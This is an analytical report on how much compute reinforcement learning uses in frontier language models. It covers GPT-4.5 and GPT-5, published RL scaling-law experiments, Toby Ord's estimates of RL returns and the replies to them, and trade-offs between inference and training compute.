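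Longer tasks are one reason RL now uses so much compute. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) presents data from Microsoft AI on a million attempts from a single day of RL. The median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science problems and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. Lambert suggests that attempts lasting an hour or more probably run to millions of tokens. By the 8N rule, a million-token attempt by a model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, 250 times as much as one of R1-Zero's 4,000-token answers. Models that grade the attempts use additional compute, and so does monitoring. OpenAI put the extra compute for monitoring its models' chains of thought at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

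### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The clearest case of capability rising without more pretraining compute came from OpenAI in 2025. In February it released GPT-4.5, its largest pretrained model up to then. OpenAI presented it as the next step in unsupervised learning (pretraining) and described reasoning as a separate way to improve models. In August it released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 very probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even counting RL.

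OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but rough numbers support the estimate that GPT-5 used less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilisation, that is 0.9 to 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. For GPT-5, it estimates that RL used 10% to 200% as much compute as pretraining. If GPT-5's pretraining was on the scale of GPT-4o's, which Epoch AI estimates at 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its total was 0.11 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The two ranges overlap only if GPT-5 was near the top of its range and GPT-4.5 was near the bottom.

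To show why a developer would make this choice, Epoch AI gives an illustration in dollars. Suppose that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same overall performance:

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Post-training relative to pretraining |
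|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million | 1% |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | 10% |

These figures are not estimates of OpenAI's real costs. Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4, or somewhat under $500 million. The tenfold saving is approximate because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. In this example, the ratio of post-training to pretraining rises tenfold because pretraining shrinks, while spending on post-training stays the same, so a higher ratio does not prove that the RL run was larger.

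Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Starting from the older recipe, tripling post-training compute would cost an extra $4 million, compared with an extra $400 million for pretraining. This cost advantage shrinks as post-training grows, and Epoch AI expected it to disappear before long.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't have time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or to keep training a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. RL needs many trial runs to get right, and each is slower and more expensive on a larger model. OpenAI was under pressure to release GPT-5 soon, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. It therefore did as much RL as it could on a smaller model in the time available. A smaller model is also cheaper to run,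 but Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

RL tasks were scarce too. Developers could pretrain on internet text, but they have to build most RL tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 code changes in public projects. Copies of websites for agents to practise on cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI bought hundreds. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year.

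Tasks also become less useful for training as a model improves. Composer 2.5 learned to solve most of its training problems during the run, so Cursor had to keep selecting and creating harder ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it did for Composer 2.

### Did OpenAI keep reusing GPT-4o?

Kourabi and Patel state that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and that post-training and RL alone drove the company's gains for 18 months. If so, a chart of pretraining FLOP would show no progress from o1 to GPT-5.

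OpenAI has not confirmed this. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that outsiders rely mainly on two clues, the knowledge cutoff and the price. Reasoning models with different knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training text ends, are unlikely to share a base, and larger models cost more to run. Neither clue is conclusive, because a developer can extend a model's knowledge by continuing its pretraining and can change prices for commercial reasons.

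Some other analysts draw a different conclusion from the same clues. They suspect that the released version of o3 was built on GPT-4.1, which they take to be a smaller model than GPT-4o. GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o, which left plenty of time to pretrain a new base model. The case for a shared base is therefore stronger for o1 than for GPT-5.

A comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 avoids part of this problem because it uses pretraining quality directly. In late 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 149 for o3. Anthropic tested the models with different settings, so the exact gap is uncertain, but GPT-4.5 was clearly the weaker model despite its better pretraining.

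### Why the strongest models stopped using more pretraining

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold in total. The two figures differ because the largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used far more compute than GPT-4 but did not clearly beat its rivals. The pause in 2024 and 2025 was therefore among the strongest models, while some developers kept building larger ones.

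One explanation is that scaling up pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Press reports in late 2024 said that companies were getting disappointing results from larger runs, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm them. It improved only slightly on GPT-4o and did worse than o3-mini, a model about 50 times cheaper to use. Within two months of releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model.

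tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tested this explanation by estimating how good GPT-4.5 should have been. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Since Meta's methods can't have changed much in that time, differences between the models mostly reflect pretraining compute. tmychow used them to work out how benchmark scores rise with compute, then applied the result to GPT-4.5, taking its pretraining to be ten times that of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or better. It looked disappointing because improved methods had already produced several smaller models that matched or beat GPT-4.

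Post-training had improved since GPT-4 and may have raised GPT-4.5's scores, which weakens this test. A clean comparison would require the models from before post-training, which OpenAI has not released. But other evidence also counts against the idea that returns to pretraining were exhausted. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, so the extra compute did improve the measure that pretraining optimizes. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining in this period. They attribute OpenAI's long reliance on one base model partly to problems with its pretraining, which it had since fixed.

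A shortage of chips better explains why no company made the next hundredfold jump. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 and probably more, using around half of the company's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Few sites could hold so many chips, and splitting a run between sites makes it less efficient. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would need to increase its capacity tenfold each year.

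GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had other ways to improve its models that took less compute. The shortage alone does not explain the drop, since OpenAI had already managed a run the size of GPT-4.5's. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that pretraining was on hold until reasoning reached the same diminishing returns. Better algorithms also produced gains with less compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to Transformer that xAI had tried to use brute force with Grok 4, which was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

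Scarce chips and cheap alternatives to pretraining reinforced each other, because a company short of chips has more reason to use each one where it achieves most. Companies had reason to favor RL as long as its early returns per dollar were higher than those of pretraining, even if returns to pretraining had not fallen. The chip shortage and the cheap early gains from RL were both temporary, and developers trained larger models again in 2026.

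### What the leading developers do not disclose

Disclosures from late 2026 set some limits on estimates of RL compute but give no RL total for any leading model. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that companies rarely share such data. Pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so the record does not show how much RL the models received.

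Anthropic also revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic later clarified that this total includes RL. RL therefore used less than 10^26 FLOP in those models, but the split between pretraining and RL remains unknown. A model could have used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 10^25 for RL, or the reverse. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, which may include Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable.

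Company-wide estimates show a larger shift. Lambert cites SemiAnalysis figures for the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI, in which pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%. The later figures are projections. They suggest that the two companies now use about eight times as much compute for post-training and RL as for pretraining, but this ratio does not apply to any single model. A company can post-train many models from one pretrained base, and much of its RL compute may go into experiments rather than final training runs.

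Even a published total would depend on what the developer chose to include. Lambert writes that in 2026 developers commonly train many specialist models with RL and then use them all to teach a single final model. Training the final model may take a small part of the total compute, so a developer that reported only that stage could greatly understate the RL compute used.

DeepSeek published enough about R1-Zero for outsiders to estimate how much compute its RL run used. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have not published enough to do this for their leading reasoning models.

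## How much capability does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

With a fixed training method, each tenfold increase in RL compute at first adds a similar amount of accuracy, but the gains shrink as the model nears a ceiling. Controlled experiments on small and medium-sized models show that the gains and the ceiling depend heavily on the pretrained model. Outsiders have only a few charts for the leading reasoning models. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used them to argue that RL gives far worse returns than pretraining or longer thinking, and that the gains available for little RL compute were nearly exhausted. Other researchers accepted part of his argument but disputed the numbers.

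### The S-shaped curve

The largest public experiment on this question comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The group, mostly at Meta and American universities, used more than 400,000 chip-hours, about four times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and on newer chips. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems they had held back from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the average share of correct answers. They fitted the results with this formula:

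R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the model's starting accuracy and C is the RL compute, measured in chip-hours. A is the ceiling, the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited RL of the same kind. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises around that point. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then almost in a straight line, then flattening.

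For the group's standard run, the fit gave a ceiling of 61%, a B of 1.92 and a midpoint of 2,542 chip-hours, where the model has half of its possible gain. With those values, the model has 93% of the gain at four times as many chip-hours and 99.5% at sixteen times as many, so extra RL of the same kind adds almost nothing after that.

The curve also made good predictions. In the longest run, of 100,000 chip-hours, a fit to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest. By the fitted values, those last 50,000 hours took the model from 93% to 98% of its possible gain. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same early hours, it implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, while the real ceiling was about 65%. (Both fits leave out the first 1,500 hours, when accuracy climbs quickly and doesn't follow the later pattern.)

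Several changes raised the ceiling:

| Run | Midpoint (chip-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 61% |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| Batches of 2,048 attempts instead of 768 | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 71% |

Three repeats of the standard run suggested a margin of error of about two percentage points for the ceiling, so all three differences are probably real. Longer answers and bigger batches slowed the model's early progress and improved its results only later, so a developer who compared them with the standard run using little compute would have wrongly chosen the standard run. The larger model had the clearest advantage, surpassing the small model's results with a sixth of the RL compute.

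Other choices, such as how to average over tokens, how to normalise the advantages, and whether to penalise long answers, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision did raise the ceiling in the group's first recipe, from 52% to 61%. But when Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then undid them one at a time, nearly every version reached the same ceiling within the margin of error. A single weak component therefore matters much less in a good recipe than in a poor one. Their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours, so using more compute with that recipe would have been counterproductive.

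These ceilings all apply to held-back problems very similar to the training problems. In the main runs, accuracy on the AIME rose along with the score on those problems, but with small batches the model stopped improving on outside tests even as that score kept rising.

### Larger models gain more from the same increase

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model systematically. They applied GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which share one design and range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure, L, is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. Within each run it followed a power law:

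log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, C is the RL compute in FLOP, and E(N) sets the starting level for each size. The exponent k is how quickly errors fall as compute grows. k rises with model size but levels off towards a maximum, K_max. For the models without instruction training, one fit gave a K_max of 0.135 and an N₀ of 13 billion parameters, the size at which k reaches half its maximum.

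For the 7-billion-parameter model, k is about 0.047, so ten times the RL compute removes about 10% of the errors. For the 72-billion-parameter model, k is about 0.114, and the same increase removes 23%. It would remove no more than 27% for a model of any size. To halve its errors, the 72-billion model would need over 400 times as much RL compute, and the 7-billion model over two million times as much.

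The levelling off also puts the largest model at a disadvantage. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one at equal compute because it needed less compute per training step and so completed more steps.

Unlike the S-curve, this formula has no ceiling, so it would eventually predict no errors. The two results are compatible if the Qwen runs covered only part of the curve. Tan and colleagues also found that an S-shaped formula with a minimum error rate fitted their data well.

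With the total amount of training held fixed, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well when it saw each problem 25 times as when it saw 25 times as many different problems once. At 100 repetitions it began to overfit. Repeating problems can therefore make up for a limited supply of RL tasks, but only up to a point. RL on mathematics problems also improved the models' scores on mathematics tests from outside the training set, but their coding and science scores barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

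### Splitting a budget between pretraining and RL

Both experiments started with already pretrained models. A developer starting from scratch also has to decide how much compute to put into pretraining. Testing that choice directly means pretraining many models and then running RL on each. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made this feasible in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by using chess.

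Researchers pretrained small language models on records of human chess games, with the moves written as tokens. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, which served as a chain of thought. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles with a single correct line of play. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move and 0 otherwise. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

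Their results fit a joint law for the two stages:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt. L is now the pretraining loss. The function f(L) is the score that a model with that loss reaches after a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, which the researchers set at 10^20 FLOP. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends on the number of parameters, N, and more strongly on the number of pretraining tokens, T.

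A model with a lower pretraining loss scores higher after the same amount of RL, and a model pretrained on more text (here, more games) also improves faster during RL. With ten times the pretraining tokens, each tenfold increase in RL adds roughly 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more than it otherwise would.

In these experiments, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and puzzle score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute rose from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP, so long RL runs did not erase the differences between pretrained models. The 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to show a ceiling. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for better-pretrained models. This is good evidence that a measure of pretraining keeps some of its predictive value after RL, at least among models that go through the same RL procedure.

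Shen and colleagues then used the law to find the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. RL's best share of total FLOP rose with the budget, from about 20% when the best model size was 50 million parameters to about 28% when it was 680 million. At small budgets, pretraining took priority because RL achieved little when it started from a weak model. As the budget grew, extra pretraining brought smaller returns, so a larger share went to RL.

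A share of 28% means about 39 FLOP of RL for every 100 of pretraining, far less than the equal amounts xAI reported for Grok 4. This does not show that xAI used too much RL, because a wide range of splits gives almost the same predicted score as the best one. The best share was also still rising at the largest budget tested, 10^21 FLOP, which is about one twenty-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4.

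The law is less accurate for the largest models tested. When the researchers predicted the 680-million-parameter runs from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the other sizes. Chess is also unusually easy to study, with 81 tokens, exact scoring and no need for knowledge of the world. When the group trained 1-billion-parameter language models on mathematical text, those with more pretraining also scored higher after RL and improved faster. But that test used a single model size and gave no estimate of the best split.

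### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a leading model. For leading models, Ord used OpenAI's two o1 charts, one for RL and one for thinking. Their horizontal axes have no numbers, but he judged that each covers a factor of about 100. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, his fuller version from November 2025, reproduces a labelled copy that confirms this.

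Over that range, 100 times more RL raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is roughly half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so the same rise takes about twice as many orders of magnitude. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would therefore take four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the compute. By the same rule, ten times more RL raises accuracy about as much as three times more thinking.

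The figure of 10,000 is approximate. Ord's percentages give about 4,300 if the lines are exactly straight, and about 11,000 if they are the middle parts of S-curves, as he supposes.

Ord checked the rule in two ways. First, he looked at OpenAI's launch chart for o3, where AIME accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, close to the predicted slope. Second, he compared how many tokens the models needed to reach the same accuracy. o3 had ten times o1's RL compute, so it should have matched o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens, and on OpenAI's chart it did. GPT-5 likewise matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks.

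The GPT-5 comparison supports the rule only weakly. A tenfold increase in RL compute would fit the rule, but OpenAI has not disclosed the amount, and a different pretrained base could also have changed how many tokens the model needed.

Despite the shallow slope, RL was a bargain at first because it started from such a small amount. Ord's cost argument compares RL with the pretraining compute of the same model, which counts as 1 here:

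| RL compute, before and after a tenfold increase | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, every row in the table gives the same improvement as making answers about three times longer. The first row is his illustration of the step from o1 to o3, in which OpenAI used 9% more training compute and avoided tripling the cost of every answer. Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, as xAI said it did for Grok 4, the same improvement requires 5.5 times as much total training compute.

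Earlier work on trading inference against training suggests that a GPT-sized step, a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. By Ord's estimate, RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching that step through RL alone would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. He estimated that developers had already raised RL compute by about that much while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by almost a million. Starting from Grok 4, he calculated, it would take a million data centres the size of xAI's and five years of the world's electricity.

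This estimate is much less certain than the factor of 10,000. It combines a slope from one mathematics exam with an exchange rate from other systems and methods, and extrapolates well beyond the range of either chart. A small error in the slope also causes a very large error in the estimate. If RL needed 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference instead of twice as many, the estimate would fall from a million to about 32,000.

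### How much a model can learn from each attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord also gave a theoretical reason to expect poor returns. The paper compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning give a model.

In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord put the figure at about 3 bits per token for most of the run. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit for a whole attempt. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or one thirty-thousandth of the pretraining figure. For an agent that writes a million tokens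 before it gets a reward, it is a hundred times lower. The model gets a full bit only if it succeeds half the time, and at a success rate of 10%, an attempt gives 0.47 bits on average.

Ord cautioned that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may fall well short of the limit in pretraining. He added that rewards for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that knowing whether a solution worked may be worth far more than knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment. He suspected that the shortage of information would limit the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. RL could then make a model excellent at the tasks its developer chose while doing little for anything else. Consistent with this, training the Qwen models in mathematics barely helped them with code or science.

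Jacob Hilton, a co-author of an earlier study of scaling laws for RL, replied that low information per token does not explain a shallow slope. Suppose that performance in pretraining is s × log₁₀ C and that RL needs 10,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount. RL performance is then

s × log₁₀(C / 10,000) = s × log₁₀ C − 4s

The curve moves four orders of magnitude to the right, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds s. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training continued.

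Hilton and Ord agreed that this can happen when attempts get longer. Ord pointed out that R1-Zero's answers grew more or less steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many attempts. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of attempts, the slope is then half what it would be with attempts of constant length. Hilton's general rule is that if length grows as the number of attempts to the power k, the slope falls by a factor of k + 1.

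Ord accepted that the information argument had the wrong shape to explain his result fully, and said he had meant it as a looser connection. Longer attempts could account for a slope half that of pretraining, but his millionfold estimate implies a slope one third that of pretraining, because a million is 100 cubed.

Hilton expected that matching a gain from pretraining would take 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of RL compute, not 3 times as many. On his guess, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, instead of a million. He reasoned that developers had at first found it cheaper to increase RL compute than to create new tasks, and that returns should improve once they increased both together. Developers could also limit the length of attempts.

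That is a far better rate, but replacing pretraining with RL would still take more compute. If a model has used equal amounts of compute for both, increasing RL compute 1,000-fold raises total training compute about 500-fold, while increasing pretraining compute 100-fold raises it about 50-fold.

### Whether more thinking could replace RL

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, objected to the exchange rate itself. In his view, Ord had compared RL and inference on the part of the curve where both still help. But a model's gains from longer thinking eventually level off, and RL can raise the point at which they do. GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both use a very large amount of inference, so their performance does not level off at the same point.

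Kokotajlo proposed testing Ord's rule on Grok 4, which had probably received at least 10,000 times as much RL as some very early version of itself. If the rule held everywhere, that early version should match the finished model when given 100 times more inference. He doubted that it would, although he was unsure how much RL had raised the limit.

Ord agreed that RL does more than improve answers of a fixed length. It had allowed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer than its predecessor's. He considered this the main benefit of RL, but thought it strengthened the argument about cost, because a developer who pays for the RL must also pay for longer answers to get most of the gain. Kokotajlo replied that the next thousandfold increase in RL compute should bring at least as much benefit as the last one, and that customers would pay more for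 a model that could do longer and more valuable tasks. He accepted that RL compute would grow more slowly once developers could no longer increase it just by moving compute from other uses.

The chess experiments give Kokotajlo only partial support. RL steadily raised the share of puzzles the models solved in one attempt, but for the larger models the share solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed, and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining raised both shares. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also made wrong moves more likely, and the two effects partly cancelled out. Repeated attempts are only one way to use inference, however, and the experiments did not test the much longer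 chains of thought that are central to Kokotajlo's argument.

Ord's October post ended by suggesting that we "may have lost the ability" to turn more compute into more intelligence. He conceded to Kokotajlo that this came across more strongly than he intended. In the November version, he changed the wording to "may be losing" and allowed for another jump or two from 10 or 100 times more RL, rather than one jump from 10 times more. He still expected progress to slow, but said his main claim was only that growth in compute would contribute less to progress than it had before.

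### Thin data and better methods

Jean-Stanislas Denain, in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreed with much of this. When a model can already solve a task with more inference, Denain wrote, adding inference is often more efficient than adding RL. He also agreed that RL makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference would have solved before, largely because the model learns to use longer outputs well. (His further argument, that the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly, concerns the price of those outputs.)

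His main objection was that the factor of 10,000 comes from only a few points on charts with missing axis numbers, for models whose training OpenAI has mostly kept secret. Ord's November version includes a labelled chart, which resolves the complaint about the axes but not the others. Almost all the direct evidence on RL still comes from one company's results on one exam.

Denain also argued that better methods can make the slope steeper. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the factor of 10,000 to 100, and RL would then scale as well as inference. Epoch AI notes that the ScaleRL experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the same improvement may not carry over. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part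 of the budget, and has probably improved it considerably since.

Performance still reaches a ceiling when the slope is steeper. ScaleRL also flattened out, and its developers raised the ceiling by using longer answers, larger batches and a larger model. Ord's rule describes what OpenAI gained from more RL with the methods and models it had in 2024 and early 2025. It is a reasonable guide to how much compute further gains would take if developers only scaled up the same training, but they usually change the method, the tasks and the pretrained model at the same time.

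## How far can running a model longer replace training it more?

Running a model longer can replace only part of its training. In board games, programming and science questions, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has needed roughly 10 to 100 times more inference compute to get the same results. This substitution usually works over a few orders of magnitude at most, and it works worst on problems that the model almost never solves. Models released in 2026 keep improving over much longer runs than their predecessors did, which may widen that range.

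### Curves of equal capability

The trade-off is easiest to see on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Each point represents a model trained with a given amount of compute and run with a given amount on each task. A curve of equal capability connects all the points with the same score. Moving left along the curve means training the model less and running it longer on each task.

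These curves are roughly L-shaped, with a slope where the two legs meet. At the left end, the curve is almost vertical because the model has had too little training for more inference to help much. For example, a model that never learned the relevant chemistry can't recover it by writing more. At the right end, the curve is nearly flat because the model already solves the task with about as little inference as the task allows, so more training saves almost none. Training and inference can replace each other only on the slope between the two legs. Epoch AI estimates that this range often covers a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns on either side.

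On the slope, the relation is approximately

log₁₀ I = k − r × log₁₀ T

T is training compute, I is inference compute per task, and k is a constant that is larger for higher scores. The exchange rate r is how many orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If r is 1.5, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 32 times as much inference compute to reach the same score.

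### Hex

Jones (2021) made an early measurement of r in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using neural networks trained to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The networks learned by playing against themselves with AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search through a tree of possible continuations before each move. The number of positions, or nodes, in the tree determines how much compute the move takes.

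Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated the snapshots by having them play each other. All the networks trained with a 64-node search. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones then varied the search at test time from 1 node to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed for a given rating by a factor of about 15, so r was about 1.2.

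The trade-off curve was also L-shaped, with a limit at each end. More training could not reduce inference below a search of one node. In the other direction, each snapshot's rating followed an S-curve as the search grew, so a larger search eventually added little.

Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position the network might encounter. A fifteenfold increase in the compute for one move is still tiny compared with the compute for a training run.

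### Five techniques for exchanging compute

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) extended the question to language models and other systems. It compared five techniques: changing a model's size relative to its training text, removing parameters after training (pruning), tree search, repeated sampling, and chain of thought.

Repeated sampling lets a developer train less. AlphaCode, which writes many programs for a problem and filters out the bad ones, could keep its performance with a tenth of the training compute if it used about 32 times more inference compute. Training a small model on extra text reduces inference compute instead. A developer could match Chinchilla's performance with a model that needs a tenth of the compute to run by using 100 times more training compute. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to cut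 one kind of compute by a factor of about ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

They thought that combining techniques could save two to three orders of magnitude, provided that the techniques worked in different ways. Pruning and extra training text, for example, both make the model smaller, so using them together gains little. The main exception was tasks where a program can check solutions with little compute and failed attempts do no harm, such as writing code that must pass tests or proving a theorem in formal notation. On these tasks, a developer could usefully use a million times more inference compute to reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000. That is an r of 2, so easy checking extended the range over which inference could replace training but did not improve the exchange rate.

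Drawing on both studies, Ord estimated in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times more inference is worth 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining, which puts r between 1 and 2. He later assumed that a thousandfold increase in inference matches a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which puts r at 1.5, the middle of that range.

All of this evidence predates reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson could not work out a range for chain of thought because developers at that time could only use it or leave it out, with no way to vary its length smoothly.

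### When a smaller model is the better choice

Which option takes less compute depends on both the exchange rate and how many answers the model will write. Suppose that DeepSeek-V3 writes 1,000 tokens per answer, and that making answers 15 times longer would help as much as ten times more training on additional text. The longer answers would take about 10^15 extra FLOP each, and the training about 3 × 10^25 extra FLOP in total. Longer answers would therefore use less compute until the model had written about 30 billion of them. A research group would never need that many, but a service with a billion users would reach that number after 30 answers per user.

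Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, built this consideration into an experiment. They compared PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of pretraining text. The larger model takes 14 times as much compute to pretrain and to run. The smaller one can use the difference for extra inference, and the two use equal compute in total when its inference grows by a factor of

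M + 3(M − 1)/R

M is the ratio of the models' sizes, here 14. R is the number of tokens the model will write in its lifetime divided by the number it was pretrained on. The 3 is the ratio of the compute per token in training, 6N, to the compute per token in use, 2N. For a lightly used model with an R of 0.16, the smaller model can use 258 times as much inference. The factor falls to 63 at an R of 0.79 and to 16 at an R of 22.

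The researchers gave the smaller model two ways to use the extra compute. In the first, they fine-tuned it to revise its answers after seeing up to four wrong ones. In the second, a separately trained scoring model judged each step of a solution, and a search program continued from the most promising steps. They tested both on 500 competition mathematics problems, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

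No single method was best at every level of difficulty. Easy problems benefited most from a long series of revisions, and hard ones from a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. With a large budget, step-by-step search made results on easy problems worse, because it found solutions that the scoring model wrongly rated highly. Revision also turned about 38% of the model's correct answers back into wrong ones, so the researchers had to choose the final answer from the whole series by voting or scoring. Matching the method to the difficulty achieved the same accuracy as choosing the best of many attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

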